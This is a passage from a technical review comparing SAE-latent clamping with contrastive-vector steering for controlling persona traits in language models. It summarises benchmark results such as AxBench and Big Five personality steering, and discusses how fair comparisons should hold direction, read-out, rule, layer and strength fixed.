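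Capping cannot make up for a poor direction. Lu and colleagues found that capping along the first principal component of their role vectors prevented fewer harmful answers than capping along the Assistant Axis. It also reduced performance on the ability benchmarks more, particularly in Qwen. Because both searches used the same one-sided rule and the same models, the extra damage must come from the direction or from how well the thresholds suited it.

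## Which method controls traits more cleanly when the two are compared?

No published study appears to have clamped a latent and bounded a contrastive vector on the same persona task, so the question has no direct answer yet. Most existing comparisons add the direction in both cases, so they show whether an SAE's decoder or a set of labelled examples supplies the better direction, but not whether clamping is better than bounding. Contrastive vectors did somewhat better than latents at steering towards topics. Results on personality traits are mixed, and combining the two sources has worked better than either alone in some tests.

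### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Latent clamping and activation capping differ in three parts of the edit. One is the read-out, the number the rule uses as a measure of how much of the trait is already present.

| Part of the edit | Latent clamping | Activation capping |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A latent's decoder direction | A contrastive vector |
| Read-out | The SAE's encoder | The projection |
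| Rule | Fixed clamp | One-sided bound |

If one method beat the other, any of these differences could be the reason. A researcher could separate their effects by starting from latent clamping and changing one part at a time, first replacing the encoder with a projection, then replacing the decoder direction with a contrastive vector, and finally replacing the fixed clamp with a bound. Adding a vector doesn't require measuring the current activation along it, so a study that compares adding a decoder direction with adding a contrastive vector under the same conditions varies only the direction.

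Both methods also have to be tested on the same model and layers. Lu and colleagues applied their floor at 8 adjacent layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, whereas latent clamping normally edits one. Depth matters a lot for latents. *Look Before You Steer* reports that 2.7% of the latents tested at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model never reached the paper's threshold for changing behaviour, compared with 46% at layer 36. A comparison at layer 36 alone could make latents look weak for reasons unrelated to the trait.

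Strength is harder to match. Suppose a latent raises a warmth score from 30 to 40 and lowers a mathematics score by one point, while a contrastive vector raises warmth from 30 to 70 and lowers mathematics by five points. The latent does less damage here, but a weaker push along the contrastive vector, enough to raise warmth only to 40, might have lowered the mathematics score by less than one point. Dividing the damage by the gain in warmth doesn't solve the problem, because damage can grow much faster than strength. In Phi-3 Mini, raising the refusal clamp from 10 to 12 almost quadrupled the drop in mathematics performance.

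A fair comparison tests each method at many strengths and compares side effects at settings where the trait scores are equal. *Persona Dosing* (2026) has a suitable design. It scales three directions, including a contrastive vector, to the same length, adds them at the same layer and tests each at 13 strengths, with ten answers per question at every strength. Testing many strengths is necessary because vectors of the same length can change a trait by very different amounts.

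### An early test on seven concepts

Templeton and colleagues made an informal comparison in an appendix to their 2024 paper. They chose seven concepts for which steering with a latent had worked and whose latents they could find quickly from one or two pairs of example texts. They built a contrastive vector for each concept from equally few texts, using the middle-layer activation at the last token of each text. They then added multiples of the vector to the model's activations and tuned the strength by hand, lowering it when the output became nonsense and raising it when nothing changed.

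For two of the concepts, gender bias and agreement, the contrastive vector worked about as well as the latent. For the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, errors in code, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the latent steered the model usefully.

The choice of the seven concepts favoured the latents because it excluded any concept on which the contrastive vector worked and the latent failed, so the latents could only tie or win. Having so few examples also severely handicapped the contrastive vectors. If two texts differ in topic, length and tone as well as in the concept, a vector built from that pair contains all of those differences. Averaging over more pairs shrinks the unrelated differences that vary randomly between pairs by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of pairs, so a vector from 100 pairs would contain about a tenth as much of them as a vector from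 one.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive vectors may match or beat latents when more examples are available, and they left a rigorous comparison to later work. They also used different editing rules as well as different directions, clamping the latents but adding the contrastive vectors. The difference in rules probably mattered less than the shortage of examples, since clamping and addition can make the same edit wherever a latent would otherwise be inactive.

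### AxBench's ranking

*AxBench* removed the shortage of examples in 2025 by providing 144 labelled texts for each concept, half with the concept and half without. It covers 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, the researchers generated answers to ten instructions at 14 steering strengths. They used five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. The table shows mean overall scores out of 2 for the methods most relevant here.

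| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

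The last two rows give the cleanest large comparison of the two kinds of direction. Both used the same layer, the same rule (addition) and the same procedure for choosing a strength. Contrastive vectors scored 45% higher on average, but both scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2. Contrastive vectors won 58.7% of the concept-by-concept comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Their advantage was mostly at the earlier layer of each model. At layer 31 of the larger model, they won only 52.2% of the time.

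ReFT-r1, which *AxBench* introduced, outscored both methods by much more than they differed from each other. It also steers by adding a single direction, but it learns that direction from the labelled texts, training it both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. Its average score was more than twice that of the contrastive vectors, so a single direction can steer much better than the usual contrastive vector does. Some of the weakness of both methods therefore comes from how they find their directions.

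*AxBench* may have put latents at a disadvantage by taking its concepts from automatic descriptions of them. If a description is wrong, the latent fails the test even when it steers well towards something else. The contrastive vector doesn't have this problem, because it comes from texts written to fit the description. The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this accounts for at least some of the latents' poor performance.

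They tried to correct for this by using the labelled texts to pick the latent that best detected each concept. The chance that a text with the concept got a higher detection score than one without it rose from about 70% to 92%, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

### Two replies about choosing latents

Arad and colleagues responded by choosing latents for their effect on the output. Dropping the latents with little effect nearly doubled the mean score at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, to 0.55. Contrastive vectors had scored between 0.16 and 0.32 on that model. The scores are not quite comparable, though, because the 0.55 mean covers only concepts whose latents passed the filter. Contrastive vectors might also score better on those concepts if some are easier to steer towards.

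Latents in late layers tend to affect the output more, so the filter could have helped just by favouring late layers. Arad and colleagues checked this by applying the filter only within the later layers, and the model still wrote words related to the concept more often. The strength of a latent's effect on the output therefore matters even among latents in the later layers.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that a common shortcut, keeping the few latents whose activations most closely track a behaviour, did not find the best latents for steering across several tasks and steering methods. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe trained on labelled examples tended to steer about equally well, possibly because the SAE had split one concept into several latents. Selecting latents by their similarity to a probe requires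 labelled examples, so it loses one of the main practical advantages of an SAE over a contrastive vector.

Jørgensen and Hansen addressed the problem of bad descriptions by matching latents to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. They developed the procedure at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and held out layer 17 as a check. On several of the 11 forums, the clamped latents came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, although prompting remained better. Removing Arad and colleagues' filter made only a modest difference, so most of the performance seems to have come from the matching.

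This shows that latents can steer far better than their original ranking suggested, but not that they are as good as LoRA. The LoRA score was measured on *AxBench*'s own concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the forum topics. Prompting also improved when they switched to the forum tags, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than an automatically generated description of a latent. LoRA and contrastive vectors might have improved for the same reason.

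*AxBench* describes choosing the strength separately for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all latents, so the difference in tuning is smaller than their account suggests. The main difference is that *AxBench* used only five instructions to choose each strength, while Jørgensen and Hansen used about 15 and averaged over many splits of their 20 instructions. Their approach did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs, so good labels may not be enough for every model and set of SAEs.

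These results all concern topics, and a method that inserts topics well can still be bad at controlling traits. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a user asked how to say "good evening" in French while the researchers clamped a latent for alcohol. The model answered correctly, then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave the response full marks for including the concept and following the instruction, and an overall score of 1.5 out of 2. Someone controlling a trait such as caution would probably count the advice about drinking as a side effect.

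### Steering the Big Five

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, compared latents with contrastive vectors on the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each dimension, a language model wrote 500 pairs of sentences describing the same situation, one with a reaction typical of a high scorer and the other with a reaction typical of a low scorer. They looked for latents that were active much more often on one side of the pairs than on the other.

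They then steered with the candidates at different strengths and kept only those that changed the model's answers in the expected way. This second step removed many latents. In a check on 723 candidates, a panel of psychologists judged that only 138 worked. One latent was active on 88% of the high-conscientiousness sentences and 10% of the low ones, but it had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

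For the final test, Zhang and colleagues chose one latent per dimension and gave the model a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that were typical of a high scorer, then the percentage of all answers that were valid. An answer was invalid if it was nonsense or did not follow the instructions. Each measure has two figures, the first for steering up and the second for steering down.

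| Dimension | Unsteered score | Latent: score | Latent: valid | Contrastive: score | Contrastive: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 70.5 | 78.5 / 62.8 | 94.2 / 99.4 | 80.7 / 42.2 | 99.3 / 98.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 87.0 | 90.4 / 82.9 | 96.1 / 98.5 | 71.5 / 76.3 | 93.0 / 80.0 |
| Extraversion | 44.6 | 66.1 / 39.7 | 98.5 / 97.2 | 29.5 / 14.3 | 92.4 / 86.2 |
| Neuroticism | 21.2 | 44.1 / 10.2 | 96.1 / 94.4 | 92.9 / 12.7 | 14.1 / 28.3 |
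| Openness | 52.1 | 54.4 / 51.6 | 95.1 / 94.7 | 61.4 / 35.2 | 93.8 / 97.1 |

The latents moved all five scores in the intended direction, although openness barely changed, and at least 94% of the answers stayed valid. The contrastive vectors were much less reliable. Those for conscientiousness and extraversion lowered the score whether the model was steered up or down. Zhang and colleagues report that about 20% of questions became unanswerable for these two traits, but their detailed results show 20% for conscientiousness and 14% for extraversion in the worse direction. Steering neuroticism upwards made the model repeat that it felt stuck, and only 14% of its answers were valid.

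Both methods used addition, so this comparison is between directions and gives no direct evidence about clamping or bounding. It also isn't fully fair, because Zhang and colleagues did not match the strengths. They set the latents to five times their maximum activation after testing several values on this model, but took the multiplier of 2 for the contrastive vectors from earlier work. A smaller multiplier for the contrastive vectors might have raised neuroticism to the latent's 44% without the repetition.

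The contrastive vectors controlled agreeableness and openness better than the latents did. For agreeableness, the gap between steering up and steering down was 38.5 points with the vector and 15.7 with the latent, and about as many answers stayed valid with either method. For openness, the gap was 26.2 points with the vector and 2.7 with the latent.

The latents also had an advantage in the choice of layer. Zhang and colleagues searched every layer for each latent, then computed the contrastive vector at the layer where they found it, which was always between 6 and 13. The best layer for a contrastive vector may well be different. Even for latents the choice isn't settled, since *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) uses both trait-promoting and trait-suppressing latents from layer 19 of the same model. The wrong layer could explain why two of the contrastive vectors lowered the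 score in both directions, and matching the strengths might not have fixed that.

A prompting baseline separated the two ends of the scale more than the latents did for extraversion and openness, and less for the other three dimensions. At least 96.8% of the baseline's answers were valid.

Valid answers are also a narrow measure of side effects. Zhang and colleagues ran a second benchmark on the latent-steered model, this one testing social skills. Turning up the extraversion latent raised the score for expressive skill from 45% to 52% but lowered ethical competence from 46% to 36%. Turning up the agreeableness latent left anger management and ethical competence unchanged but lowered creative skill from 63% to 47%. Some of these changes may be noise, since the creative scores seem to come from only about 30 questions.

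Zhang and colleagues regard such changes as a sign that the latents are faithful to human personality, because psychologists have found similar trade-offs in people. This is a reasonable argument that the latents represent something like personality traits, but a loss of ethical competence is still a side effect for someone who only wants to make a model more outgoing. Zhang and colleagues did not run this benchmark with contrastive vectors, so their results don't show whether latents or contrastive vectors cause fewer such changes.

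### Combining an SAE with a contrast

Researchers can also combine the two sources. As described earlier, Wang, Wu and colleagues refined a contrastive vector by subtracting irrelevant latents and adding missing ones. They also tested a method that steers only with latents selected from an SAE, so the study compares three approaches.

| Method | Sycophancy | Average of five behaviours |
|---|---|---|
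| No steering | 2% | 37.6% |
| Selected latents only | 4% | 39.2% |
| Contrastive vector | 20% | 45.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 10% | 46.4% |
| Contrastive vector refined with an SAE | 34% | 56.4% |

Here the latents alone had almost no effect, although the same SAE helped repair a contrastive vector. Templeton and colleagues found the reverse for sycophancy, perhaps partly because of the number of examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues used 50 pairs per behaviour, which is few but far more than one or two. They also note that selecting latents by activation alone often picks up ones for punctuation or very common words, so the selection method may matter too.

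The refined vector had more settings to tune, with three strengths and the number of latents to add all chosen separately for each behaviour. This could explain part of its lead. The scores also show that the refined vector was more effective, but they don't show whether it controlled behaviour more cleanly.

In *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs*, Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) divide the Big Five into 30 narrower facets, such as assertiveness, with 250 positive and 250 negative sentences for each. They take the difference between the SAE latents' average activations on the two sets and keep only the most informative latents. They then train the remaining values to move negative examples towards the average positive example and away from the average negative one. The SAE's decoder turns the result into a vector to add to the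 residual stream.

Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B played the roles of 26 characters. A judge inferred each character's personality from its answers, and the character counted as correct only if all five dimensions were right. The SAE-based vectors and ordinary contrastive vectors were about equally accurate, never differing by more than one character. But on Mistral, 26% to 29% of answers had faults such as repetition or falling out of character with contrastive vectors, compared with 3% to 7% with SAE-based vectors. Neither method produced such faults on Qwen.

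Adding a personality description to the prompt widened the gap on Mistral. The SAE-based vectors then got 85% to 88% of the characters right, while the contrastive vectors fell to between 38% and 46%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the SAE gives a purer direction with less irrelevant content. But they added the contrastive vector at every layer and the SAE-based one at a single middle layer, which they acknowledge affects performance. Many small additions could easily cause more repetition than one, whatever their direction. Adding the contrastive vector at the same single layer would have separated these explanations.

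The dictionary alone can't explain the good results either. When Tang and colleagues removed the part of training that contrasts positive with negative examples, accuracy fell below that of the untrained vector. Much of the benefit evidently came from using labels well, as it did for ReFT-r1.

A third hybrid uses the SAE only to describe what a change in behaviour should look like. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, records how often each latent is active in text of the desired kind and in other text. If latent $i$ is active with probability $p$ in one and $q$ in the other, its contribution to the difference between them is

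$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2},$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of an event with probability $p$. This measure gives more weight to changes in rare latents. A rise from 1% to 11% contributes about 0.037, five times as much as a rise from 45% to 55%, which contributes about 0.007. Morise then builds a vector, a few latents at a time, that should reduce the total difference as much as possible. A separate limit excludes latents that would move the model too far from general text.

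The study tested whether steering could make a model ask a particular type of question about a topic, such as one about causes or evidence. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method beat an earlier way of using an SAE to clean contrastive vectors on six of the seven question types, and on Gemma 2 9B it did better on most types. However, question types are not persona traits, and the study compares two hybrid methods.

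Morise, however, handles strength better than most of these studies. Each method's reported score is the best it achieved while its rating for fluency and format stayed above a fixed level, 4.5 out of 5 for Llama and 4.9 for Gemma. Holding the side effect fixed and comparing the intended effect is as fair as holding the intended effect fixed and comparing the side effect. If Zhang and colleagues had required 95% valid answers, for example, they would have had to look for a gentler neuroticism vector before drawing a conclusion.

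### Where the two methods have not met

The table gives examples of studies of single directions, sorted by the rule each study used and the source of its direction. An encoder read-out needs an SAE, so it doesn't apply to a plain contrastive vector.

| Rule and read-out | SAE decoder direction | Direction from labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | *AxBench*, Zhang and colleagues | *AxBench*, Zhang and colleagues |
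| Fixed clamp, encoder | Templeton and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen | Does not apply |
| Fixed clamp, projection | Possibly Louapre | *Thinking Leakage* |
| One-sided bound, encoder | *AxBench* (minimum clamp) | Does not apply |
| One-sided bound, projection | No known study | Lu and colleagues, Meek and colleagues |

Addition is the only rule that the same study has used with both kinds of direction, and its results may not apply to the other rules. For example, the contrastive vector for neuroticism might have done much better with a floor. The model's repetitive text could well have contained many tokens already far along the direction, which addition would push further and a floor would leave unchanged.

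A latent that works well with addition could also fail with a bound. In sentences describing conscientious behaviour, about 86% of the strongest activations of Zhang and colleagues' conscientiousness latent were on full stops. This did not matter for their experiment because they used addition, which ignores the latent's current activation. A cap that used the encoder would act mostly at the ends of sentences and a floor mostly elsewhere, regardless of how conscientious the text was at that point.
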